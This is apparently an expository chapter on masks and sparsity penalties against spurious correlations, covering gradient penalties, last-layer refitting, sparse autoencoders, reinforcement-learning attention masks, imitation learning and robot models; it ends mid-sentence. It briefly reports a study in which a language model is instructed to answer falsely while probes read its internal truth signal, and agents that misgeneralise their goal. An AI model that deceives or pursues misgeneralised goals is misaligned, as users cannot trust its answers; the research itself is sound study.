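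Lin, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Self-supervised Recommendation*, trained global masks on user and item features, with random gates but no size penalty. They had no labelled environments, so they created some by automatically grouping similar user–item pairs. They then penalised differences between the groups in how the loss responded to each mask entry. In their job data, people with four or six years of experience tended to respond to full-time jobs, while those with five or seven did not, a pattern unlikely to reflect real preferences. The trained mask removed the years-of-experience feature.

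On food recommendations with shifted test data, the masked model's top 50 suggestions included 2.27% of users' choices, compared with 1.23% for the same kind of network without the mask and 1.80% for the best competing method. On the job data, its lead over the best competitor was negligible, at 55.49% compared with 55.45% for the top ten suggestions. Selecting features only for how informative they were did not consistently improve results. The mask alone was not enough, since removing the penalty on differences between groups made the masked model clearly worse on the shifted food data.

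Automatic grouping can also destroy the invariance it is meant to reveal. Suppose we pool the photographs from the two countries and an algorithm sorts them by background, putting pasture in one group and sand in the other. The pasture group is 85% cows and the sand group 15%. When the hump column indicates a cow, the animal is a cow 96% of the time in the first group but only 41% of the time in the second. The hump now looks unstable, while the background is constant within each group, so we can't compare its relationship to the label between groups. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting data by arbitrary variables can have this effect. In Lin and colleagues' tests on the food data, two groups worked better than one, but most of that improvement disappeared with four.

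## Adding human judgement about which features to drop

If every cow in every collection stands on pasture, splitting the data into environments will not reveal that pasture is a spurious cue, but a person can see that it is not part of the animal. In a table like the running example, they can delete the background column. A size penalty then removes the hundred coin tosses, leaving the three core cues and a deployment error of 10.4%.

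Photographs are harder because no single input feature represents pasture. A person can mark the pasture in each picture, collect some pictures in which the background doesn't match the animal, or inspect a trained network's internal features and remove those that respond to pasture.

### Marking irrelevant regions

Suppose someone marks each pixel of a training photograph with a 1 if it is irrelevant to the label and a 0 if it may matter. Call this list of marks a, for annotation. (This reverses the convention for feature masks.) Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017 to penalise a model's sensitivity to the marked pixels. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, write the resulting loss as

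training loss + λ × ‖a ⊙ slope of f at x‖² + β × (sum of squared weights).

The slope has one entry per pixel, the rate at which the output changes with that pixel. Multiplying the slope by a keeps only the entries for marked pixels, and the penalty adds up their squares. This penalty applies only to features that a person has rejected, whereas a size penalty is the same for every feature. A large enough λ can therefore suppress a rejected cue however well it predicts the label.

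Researchers often use these slopes to explain predictions, on the assumption that a pixel with a steep slope mattered. This works for a linear model, whose slope is the same everywhere, but a network's slope varies from point to point, and the penalty checks it only at the training examples. Suppose b is 1 for pasture and −1 for sand, and the model's output is

f(b) = (3b − b³) / 2.

The model relies entirely on the background, since its output is 1 on pasture and −1 on sand. Yet the slope, 1.5 × (1 − b²), is 0 at both values of b, and the penalty is also 0.

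Heo and colleagues proved a related result for Gaussian processes, a family of smooth regression models. Even with a slope of 0 at every training point, the output can vary with the irrelevant feature unless the whole model is very smooth. The last term of the loss, with strength β, provides this smoothness in a network, but it makes the model less sensitive to the core features too.

They therefore change the marked pixels during training and penalise the effect on the predictions. The extra term is the highest loss the model reaches when each marked pixel's value can change by up to κ. Finding this maximum exactly is impractical, so they approximate it with random noise, a search for the most harmful change, or interval bounds. Interval bounds are computed by passing a range of values through the network layer by layer, which gives a range that contains every possible output, but they work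 poorly for large networks.

The changes have to be big enough. In the example above, moving b from 1 to 0.9 only lowers the output to 0.986, while moving it to −1 reverses the prediction.

Random noise also works badly when the marked region is large. Heo and colleagues considered a linear model with D irrelevant features that all equal the label in training, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds random noise to the irrelevant features, their combined weight is D/(D + K). With K = 10, this weight is 50% for ten irrelevant features and 99% for a thousand. It grows because the independent noise averages out across the features.

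Combining the two penalties can solve this problem. In one test on pictures of handwritten digits, half of each picture was a decoy that revealed the label. Accuracy on the worst group was 46.2% with the slope penalty alone, 47.6% with interval bounds alone and 95.0% with both.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, instead penalise the steepest slope anywhere within a set distance of the training example when only the marked features change. In the example above, the slope reaches 0.285 within 0.1 of b = 1, so this penalty detects the reliance on background even though the output has hardly changed. If the slope stays below δ all the way from sand to pasture, the output can change by at most 2δ. They approximate the steepest slope by random sampling, a search or interval bounds.

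The table gives worst-group accuracy in their experiments. The tasks were to recognise digits with an added decoy, to tell cancerous from harmless skin lesions when many harmless ones have a coloured patch beside them, and to recognise diseased leaves photographed in a laboratory.

| Training method | Digits | Skin lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Slope penalty at the training examples | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
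| The same, with interval bounds on the output | 88.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Steepest nearby slope, by sampling | 88.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Steepest nearby slope, by search | 89.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Steepest nearby slope, by interval bounds | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

One version or another of the new penalty gives the best result in each column, but some results vary a lot between runs. The sampled version's standard deviation on the leaves, for example, was 29 points. Ghitu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for their method's advantage, that penalising changes in the output neglects the model's curvature. But interval bounds on the output over the whole region already include the effect of curvature, so the case for the new penalty rests on experiments like these.

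The leaf test may also be easier than real deployment. Heo and colleagues, who used the same leaf data, had no pictures from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the backgrounds of their test pictures with a constant colour. Any method that makes a model ignore the background should do well on such a test.

### Getting the marks

Marking every picture by hand is slow and may not be necessary. Ghitu and colleagues report that their method still works when only 20% of the training examples have marks. On the decoy digits, the version with interval bounds did about equally well with any share of marked examples above zero. Planted decoys look similar across pictures, so a few marks probably describe them all, whereas natural backgrounds vary more. Ghitu and colleagues also found that the quality of the marks mattered more than their number. However, *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively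 Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that a few rough boxes can reduce reliance on spurious features.

People can also judge a network's internal features and use the network to mark the pixels. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) took the five internal features that best predicted each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each class-feature pair, five crowd workers looked at pictures that strongly activated the feature and decided whether it belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority judged 4,370 pairs core and 630 spurious. The areas where each feature was active then served as marks on more than a million pictures. In a second survey, workers confirmed that the marks picked out the same thing across pictures for 96% of the core pairs and 87% of the spurious ones.

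Singla and colleagues trained networks with random noise and a slope penalty outside the core regions of pictures. These networks were 12 percentage points more accurate than ordinary ones on test pictures with noise outside the core regions, and they did no worse on clean pictures. Because the training noise resembled the test noise, the gain could be smaller when backgrounds change naturally.

### Refitting the last layer

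A person can also supply examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a method called deep feature reweighting, which trains a network in the ordinary way and then replaces its last layer. The new layer is fitted by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, using a small data set in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. Someone has to record the cue for each of these examples. As in the lasso, the weights act as a global mask, here on the network's internal features.

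Dropping the features that people judge irrelevant can work only if the network has learned the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on pictures with mixed backgrounds but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could therefore recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

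They also refitted the last layer without the L1 penalty, which helps to separate the contribution of the penalty from that of the balanced data. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Last layer | Waterbirds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Refitted on balanced data, no L1 penalty | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Refitted on balanced data, with L1 penalty | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The balanced data account for 71% of the total gain on Waterbirds and 94% on hair colour. The L1 penalty adds 5.2 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 on hair colour. On Waterbirds, the new layer had 2,048 features and was trained on only about 500 examples, so an L1 penalty should help as it does with coin-toss columns. Since balancing makes the background uninformative, the penalty can remove background features too.

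The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of balance, because the balanced pictures were also new to the network. Refitting the last layer with an L1 penalty on a balanced selection of the original training pictures gave 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on hair colour. A network's internal features can differ on pictures it has already fitted, so a last layer fitted on those pictures may work less well on new ones.

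A network can learn good features from data other than the task's own training set. On Waterbirds, a network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% after refitting, while one without ImageNet pretraining reached only 53.9%. A very reliable cue can also stop a network from learning the core features properly, as LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem would suggest. In a five-class version of the coloured digits, refitting gave 93.8% when colour matched the label in 80% of the training pictures, but 77.3% when it always matched.

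Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the method on Waterbirds and on skin lesions. Refitting set 65% of the last-layer weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on skin lesions. Accuracy on water birds over land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, and accuracy on cancerous lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%.

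The improvement on skin lesions may have little to do with the patch. Only harmless lesions had patches in training, so a network that relies on patches should miss more cancers when a patch is added. But the original network was right on 65.0% of cancerous lesions with an added patch, about the same as without one. Cancers made up 12% of the training pictures but half of the balanced set, so refitting probably made the model predict cancer more often. Consistent with this, its accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%.

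Le and colleagues also examined individual internal features. Some responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images that had one, and the refitted layer kept some of these. The evidence comes from a few example pictures and heat maps, which can mislead.

Mixed features are a problem for any mask. Suppose one internal feature equals hump + pasture and another equals pasture. A last layer can recover the hump by giving the two features weights of 1 and −1. A mask of zeros and ones can only keep or drop each feature, so it has to either keep some pasture or lose the hump.

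### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to separate mixed internal features. It is a small network that takes the list x of a model's internal activations, turns it into a longer list h, and reconstructs x from h:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vh + c.

Training adjusts W, b, V and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|h₁| + |h₂| + …).

The penalty makes most entries of h zero for any one input. Each entry, or SAE feature, is then meant to represent something a person can recognise, such as pasture or female pronouns. This training does not use the labels, so the penalty does not favour a cue for predicting them well. The training produces a new list of features, and a person decides which ones to drop.

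Marks and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2024, called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). It has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect a classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the features judged irrelevant to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further with those features removed.

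One test of this approach used short biographies of nurses and professors. In the training data, everyone in one profession was a woman and everyone in the other was a man, so a classifier could fit the labels equally well using gender or profession. The classifier was a linear probe on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its accuracy was 63% on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. Accuracy rose to 88.5% after a person removed 55 SAE features, and to 93% with further training, the same as a probe trained on unbiased data.

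Much of this success came from features of individual words. Ten of the 55 SAE features were from the model's embedding layer, which represents each token before the model uses any context.

| SAE features removed | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76% |
| The 10 in the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |

The other 45 do nearly as well on average, but the embedding features matter much more for the worst group. No autoencoder is needed to get a similar result. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then training a probe on the model's first layer, gives 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group. (On the fourth layer, which Marks and colleagues used, accuracy with this method is 86.5%.)

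The biographies are therefore too easy a test to show whether SHIFT can remove a cue that no list of words captures. SHIFT does have one advantage over deleting words, because inspecting the SAE features may reveal a cue that nobody suspected.

### Fifty labelled pictures

Judging SAE features by eye takes time, and their meaning isn't always clear. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues instead have people label whether the spurious cue is present in a small set of pictures. They train an SAE on the activations just before a network's last layer, then set to zero the 1% of SAE features that correlate most strongly with the cue. Finally, they reconstruct the activations and pass them to the unchanged last layer.

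As few as 50 pictures can be enough, 25 with the cue and 25 without, and they can all have the same label. Using a single label helps in medicine, where cancers with a coloured patch may be too rare to collect. It also prevents an SAE feature from correlating with the background merely because it predicts the label. For example, among pictures of water birds alone, the background varies but the label doesn't.

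The table compares this method with refitting the last layer, again by worst-group accuracy. AlexNet is an older and simpler network than ResNet50.

| Data and network | Original | Refitted, 100 pictures | Refitted, 800 pictures | SAE method, 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 51.6% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 73.0% | 74.3% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 57.0% | 45.6% |
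| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.4% | 81.8% |

With few labelled pictures, the SAE method did better in three of the four cases. But it gains little from more labels, so refitting does clearly better on skin lesions with AlexNet once there are 800 pictures. On Waterbirds with AlexNet, refitting is better even with 100.

Ahsan and colleagues also report that accuracy stays roughly level until they remove more than 70% of the SAE features. An engineer therefore doesn't need extra labelled pictures to choose the percentage. But this also means that removing many unrelated features would hardly affect accuracy, so good accuracy is weak evidence that the method has removed only the cue.

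### When one feature absorbs another

A mask on SAE features works as intended only if each feature represents the same thing wherever it occurs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a common failure, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific one is active instead. For example, a feature that seems to represent "starts with S" is active on many such words but not on "short", which has its own feature.

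The sparsity penalty causes feature absorption. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* gives the example of "animal" and "elephant". Every elephant is an animal, so an SAE that represents the two separately has both features active in a text about elephants, for a penalty of 2λ. If the elephant feature instead reconstructs both "elephant" and "animal", and the animal feature is active only for other animals, the reconstruction is still perfect but the penalty on the elephant text falls to λ.

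That calculation lets the elephant feature's column of V grow longer, which is a version of the rescaling loophole. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing the length of each column at 1. If "animal" and "elephant" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the combined feature then needs an activation of √2, so the penalty with absorption is about 1.41λ, which is still less than the 2λ without it.

Setting the animal feature to zero in such an SAE removes "animal" from texts about cats and dogs but not from texts about elephants. A spurious cue can survive in the same way. If the SAE has a general feature for pasture and a specific one for Alpine pasture, removing the general feature may leave the specific one in place.

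The penalty could also merge a core feature with a spurious one. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* found that, depending on the strength of the penalty, absorption can occur even when two features only tend to appear together, without one always implying the other. In the running example, 85% of cows stand on pasture, so an SAE with enough room could reduce the penalty by learning a single feature for "cow on pasture". Dropping that feature to remove the pasture would also remove the cow in most photographs. This is a calculation, not an experimental finding, but it suggests that SAE features may be least reliable when the cue and the core feature nearly always occur together, which is when people most need them.

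Several changes to training reduce absorption. In the toy models, using the same weights for W and V removed it. Matryoshka SAEs require the first part of the feature list to reconstruct the activations on its own, which makes it harder for a general feature to miss cases where it applies.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, trained Matryoshka SAEs on text with a random 30% of the tokens replaced by dots, so that words that usually occur together did so less often. With about 20 active SAE features per token, this raised their absorption score (higher means less absorption) from 86.1 to 88.5 on one language model and from 90.8 to 94.6 on another. Allowing more active features helped more. With 160 active features and no replaced tokens, the first model's score was 97.4, so a stricter limit on active features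 comes with more absorption.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues also trained probes on SAE features and tested them on data from new conditions. Replacing tokens improved the results by 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points on the two models, but probes trained directly on the original activations still did better.

Even a clean feature may be spurious for one class and core for another. Singla and colleagues found an internal feature, probably for mountains, that crowd workers judged spurious for the classes "ski", "marmot" and "Alpine ibex" but core for "mountain", "valley" and "volcano". A global mask would have to keep or drop it for all six, so each class needs its own decision.

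### What a probe reads and what a model uses

A feature can represent something clearly without affecting what the model does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, to answer falsely when asked whether factual statements were true. A linear probe can read from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They asked whether the SAE features that the probe depends on also determine the model's answer.

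They ranked the SAE features in two ways, by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 2 of the top 16 were the same in both rankings. They also trained a mask with an L1 penalty. Let fᵢ be the activation of SAE feature i and cᵢ the effect of one unit of it on the probe's reading. The mask entries aᵢ, between 0 and 1, minimise

(probe's reading − sum of aᵢfᵢcᵢ)² + λ × (sum of aᵢ),

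with the first term averaged over the statements and scaled to the spread of the readings. The fᵢ and cᵢ are fixed, so the rescaling loophole does not arise. The mask selects features that reproduce the probe's reading, and the model's answers play no part in its training.

To find out which features affect the answers, Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 at a time and let the model continue.

| SAE features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
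|---|---|---|
| Selected by the mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction shifted the probe's reading three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. The mask did better than the ranking by direction because it also accounts for how active each feature is. A feature can match the probe's direction and still contribute nothing if it is rarely active. But the mask had the largest effect on both the reading and the answers, so it doesn't separate the features the probe reads from those the model uses, which only the removal experiment can do.

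Removing features can change a model's answers without making them more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that were high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one SAE. That SAE failed to reconstruct about a fifth of the activations, measured by squared length, and a mask on its features cannot remove a cue that lies in the missing part.

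## Masks for agents that act in new situations

The features that matter to an agent, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game, can change from one action to the next. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, give the example of two billiard balls, which affect each other's next positions only when they are about to collide. A fixed mask on the links between objects must keep every link that ever matters, so if any two objects can collide, it keeps nearly all of them. In a simulated world of balls, ladders and cannons, a model with a fixed mask got 8.8 links wrong on average, compared with 1.2 for a model that computed a new mask at each moment.

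An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using rewards instead of labels. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) calls a policy sparse-dependent if a small part of the input is enough to choose each action, even if that part changes from one action to the next. In the game CoinRun, for example, a character crosses obstacles to reach a coin, and its next move may depend only on its immediate surroundings and the coin's location.

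A per-input mask can follow such changes, but the network that computes it must also work on new scenes. If that network hides features the policy needs, it doesn't help that the policy would have used them well.

### Masking the picture

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) trains a small network that takes each video frame and multiplies every pixel by a number between 0 and 1. The network has no size penalty and learns from the same loss as the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Training also uses copies of the frames blended half and half with unrelated photographs.

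They tested agents on six simulated control tasks with unfamiliar videos playing in the background. These are the average scores:

| Training frames | No mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 175 | 183 |
| Original and blended | 481 | 664 |

The mask made little difference without the blended frames. If the background never changes in training, the loss puts little pressure on the network to darken it, as with the pixel that was always red. Blending makes the background vary while the right action stays the same.

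In *Ignorance is Bliss*, Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023) added an L1 penalty on the mask and replaced hidden pixels with random noise. They trained on videos with distracting backgrounds and tested without the distractions. On a simulated running task with expert training data, the average score was 24.7 without masks, 10.8 with random masks and 106.0 with learned masks.

Much of that gain came from training the rest of the model on both masked and unmasked pictures. With masked pictures alone, the score was 49.4. Training on both also lets the agent run without the masking network after training, so the mask never has to work on a new scene.

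### Masking the links between parts of the picture

Horsch and colleagues keep the mask in use after training but change how the agent computes it. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of tokens, each describing one area and its position. Attention layers then update each token with a weighted average of the others. The mask applies to the links between tokens, in four steps:

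1. For each pair of tokens i and j, the network computes the probability that the link is open, sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ + β). Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens, the dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and β sets how many links tend to be open at the start of training.
2. It draws a 1 (open) or a 0 (closed) with that probability. A closed link drops out of the weighted average.
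3. It counts the open paths from the input tokens to the final output.
4. An extra loss pushes this count towards a target.

Counting paths is necessary because information can travel through several layers. Suppose a game has three tokens, for an enemy, a ball and the player. In the first layer, only the link from the enemy to the ball is open, and in the second, only the link from the ball to the player. The enemy can still affect the player through the ball. Let M¹ and M² be the tables of open links in the two layers, and let I be the table that connects each token to itself, since every token also carries its own content forward. The product

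(M² + I)(M¹ + I)

then gives the number of paths between each pair of tokens. If the output reads only the player token, there are three open paths, one from each input. With every link open there would be 48, so the open share is about 6%.

The extra loss is

(α − open paths / possible paths)²,

averaged over the training observations. Horsch and colleagues set α, the target share, to 0.05. This loss penalises having too few paths as well as too many. Lei and colleagues, who devised the link mask and the path count, fixed the prediction loss instead. Their method closes as many paths as it can while predicting about as well as a model with every link open. As with other masks, a penalty of fixed strength had been hard to tune.

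Targeting a small share of paths limits how densely the network combines its inputs, but doesn't force it to ignore any of them. With n tokens and L attention layers, there are n(n + 1)^L possible paths. For 64 tokens and two layers that is 270,400, so a 5% target allows 13,520 paths, but 64 are enough to connect every token to the output.

### Why pairs should generalise better

An input mask like the one used by Grooten and colleagues depends on the whole picture, so an unfamiliar object in one corner can change the mask everywhere. In the first attention layer of the sparse policy, whether each link is open depends on only two tokens, so nothing else in the scene can affect it.

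New scenes often consist of familiar pairs. If each of 64 areas can contain one of ten things, there are 10⁶⁴ possible scenes, and training can cover almost none of them. But there are only about 410,000 combinations of two positions and their contents, and a network that has learned how to treat each combination can compute the first layer's mask for any scene. This is the same advantage that rules using few features have under Aaronson and colleagues' theorem, applied here to the rule that computes the mask.

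The advantage weakens in later layers, because their tokens already contain information from other tokens. Horsch and colleagues argue that closing links in the early layers limits this mixing, so that later masks also depend on few inputs. They test this by experiment but do not prove it. Even in the first layer, whether the policy ignores a token entirely depends on the whole scene, since any other token might have an open link to it.

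### Results on new game levels

Horsch and colleagues used ten games from Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. They trained each agent on 200 levels for 25 million steps and tested it on 100 new levels, repeating this with 10 random seeds. The table gives the average return (total reward per game) for seven of the games. Each game has its own reward scale.

| Game | Unmasked attention, training | Unmasked attention, test | Input masking, test | Sparse masking, training | Sparse masking, test |
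|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 5.33 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 13.24 | 10.95 |
| Bigfish | 14.42 | 11.32 | 11.96 | 26.51 | 21.61 |
| Chaser | 3.19 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 9.33 | 8.73 |
| Maze | 5.78 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 9.77 | 5.41 |
| Fruitbot | 31.45 | 30.07 | 29.61 | 32.49 | 30.74 |
| CoinRun | 9.68 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 9.51 | 8.84 |
| Leaper | 9.74 | 8.88 | 8.39 | 9.75 | 9.11 |

Sparse masking nearly tripled the test return on dodgeball, where the player mostly reacts to what is nearby. It brought no clear gain on fruitbot, CoinRun or leaper. The coin in CoinRun is worth 10 and the unmasked agent already scored 8.42, so there was little room for improvement. A standard image network without attention scored 8.92.

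Better generalisation can explain only part of the benefit of sparse masking on dodgeball. Sparse masking raised the return by 7.9 on the training levels and by 7.1 on new levels, so most of the benefit is that the agent learned the game better. It also raised the share of the training return that the agent kept on new levels from 72% to 83%, which a better mask on unseen scenes could explain.

The comparison is also unfair to input masking. Horsch and colleagues describe no blended frames or size penalty for the input-masking agent, and Grooten and colleagues had found that their own mask has little effect without blending.

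Sparse masking helps little on maze because a wall almost anywhere can determine which way the agent should turn, so the mask can't leave much out. With sparse masking, the agent's return was 9.77 on the training mazes but 5.41 on new ones. It had apparently memorised the 200 training mazes despite the masking. When Horsch and colleagues varied the target share, every level of sparsity they tried helped on dodgeball, but the benefit on maze stayed small.

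### A coin at the end of every level

New Procgen levels test whether an agent ignores irrelevant detail. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard procedure, which draws test levels from the full range the generator can produce. Colours, backgrounds and layouts vary between levels, but a cue that the generator always pairs with the reward is just as reliable in the test.

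CoinRun contains such a cue, because the coin is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Agents trained in a maze game with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

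A sparse mask gives no protection here. An agent that always heads right doesn't need to use the coin's position, so a mask can remove the coin on the training levels without lowering the reward. Horsch and colleagues' CoinRun score of 8.84 could come from a policy that heads for the coin or from one that always heads right.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. The maze required more variation, and agents kept using location as a cue until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

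### Cues that the expert causes

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, and those actions can themselves produce spurious cues. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a model that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When the model drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never brakes.

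A size penalty makes this worse. Suppose the expert repeats the previous action in 95% of time steps, and three features of the road together determine every action. Copying the previous action has an error of 0.05 and uses one feature, so its penalised loss is 0.05 + λ. Using the three road features has no error and a penalised loss of 3λ, which is higher whenever λ is above 0.025. But in deployment the previous action is the model's own, so a car that starts at a standstill and copies its previous action never moves.

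Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the problem. In driving results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, a model that also received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not. But when driving, it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes choosing a mask by the reward the agent earns when using it. The method first trains one network to imitate the expert under random masks, giving it the mask along with the masked features so that it learns a policy for each one. It then runs the policy with different masks and records the total reward of each run. A linear model estimates how much each mask entry contributes to the reward, and the search tries the promising entries more often. The size of the mask does not affect the choice. A mask that keeps the brake light earns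 little reward as soon as the agent's actions replace the expert's.

On two simple control tasks, the search found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of runs. In the video game Pong, with the previous action printed on the screen, it kept the ball and paddles and dropped the printed digit. The result is a global mask, so no masking network has to work on new scenes. But the search needs either an environment where the agent can fail safely or an expert who can answer questions about new situations, and asking the expert did not work on the video games. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoided both requirements by varying the system's starting state. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a true cause.

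The search also works less well when features are mixed. After de Haan and colleagues rotated the inputs of one task, the score fell from −137 to −145 when they chose the mask by reward, and from −140 to −165 when they chose it by asking the expert. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the features don't need to be separate. Its proof shows that the features that cause an action determine it, up to random noise, even when the features influence one another. It doesn't show that a mask of zeros and ones can remove a cue from a feature that also carries core information.

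Their experiment is more persuasive. Two simulated robot arms learned to pass a red cube from one to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed places. Without the irrelevant cubes, the success rate was 23% for the ordinary policy, 48% with a random mask and 82% with a mask chosen by reward. Training under random masks therefore accounts for a good part of the gain. Varying the irrelevant cubes during training gave a higher success rate, 91%, when the training scenes were close enough to the test scenes.

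### Robots in 2026

Large robot models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, still make such mistakes. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task of packing a fast-food order. Every training example began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one first. The models learned to treat a single remaining burger as a sign that the burger had already been packed. In altered versions of the task, they skipped the burger and reached for the fries.

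Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use human judgement to direct a robot model's attention in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*. People mark the relevant objects in the first frame of a video, and a tool extends the resulting masks to later frames. A small network learns to predict these masks from a picture and an instruction. While the robot model trains on a new task, an extra loss penalises differences between the mask and the model's attention to each part of the picture. There is no penalty on mask size. After training, the robot uses the original pictures without any mask, so the mask network only has to work on the training data.

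The table gives success rates for π0.5, one of the four robot models tested, when the scene contained something irrelevant that was absent in training.

| Task | Ordinary training | With mask guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking (simulated) | 61% | 88% |
| Kitchen (simulated) | 22% | 59% |
| Drawer assembly (real) | 30% | 67% |
| Closet storage (real) | 23% | 53% |
| Cloth folding (real) | 47% | 57% |

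Each success rate for a real robot comes from 30 attempts, so the improvement in cloth folding, from 14 successes to 17, could be chance. The other gains are large. But most of these tests add stray objects, such as spare furniture parts, so they measure resistance to irrelevant detail, as the Procgen levels do. The closet test comes closer to testing for a spurious cue, because a door that was always closed in training is open.

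In one training run, the extra loss and the ordinary loss pushed the model in conflicting directions in 56% of the steps. Sun and colleagues removed the conflicting part of the mask's influence each time, because training became unstable otherwise. The mask can therefore influence the model only in ways that don't directly work against copying the demonstrations.

If engineers know which input is the problem, they can leave it out. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a small correction module to a robot model whose weights stay fixed. When a human operator takes over, the module learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the robot model had planned. If the module receives the planned action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly. Guo and colleagues proved that, however much data the module has, its task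 is then equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. That is too hard for a small module with few examples, so they withhold the planned action, which amounts to fixing one mask entry at 0. With two hours of human data, the success rate of the robot model π0.5 at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, though this gain reflects the whole method and not just the missing input.

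## Small masks and deliberate manipulation

Most of the shifts described so far, such as cows appearing on beaches, were accidental. But spammers rewrite messages until they get past the filter, and malware authors do the same with programs. A cue that works well in ordinary deployment can become spurious as soon as someone has a reason and an easy way to change it.

### Two worst cases

Suppose a spam filter computes the score

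w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

and blocks a message if the score is positive. If an attacker can change every feature by at most ε, the most harmful plan is to move each one by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The sum in brackets is the L1 size of the weights, so an L1 penalty limits this kind of damage.

If the attacker can change only k features, but each by as much as D, the best targets are the features with the largest weights. The score then falls by

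D × (sum of the k largest absolute weights),

which is at most kD times the largest one. The table compares a model with weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and one with weights (1, 1, 1, 1).

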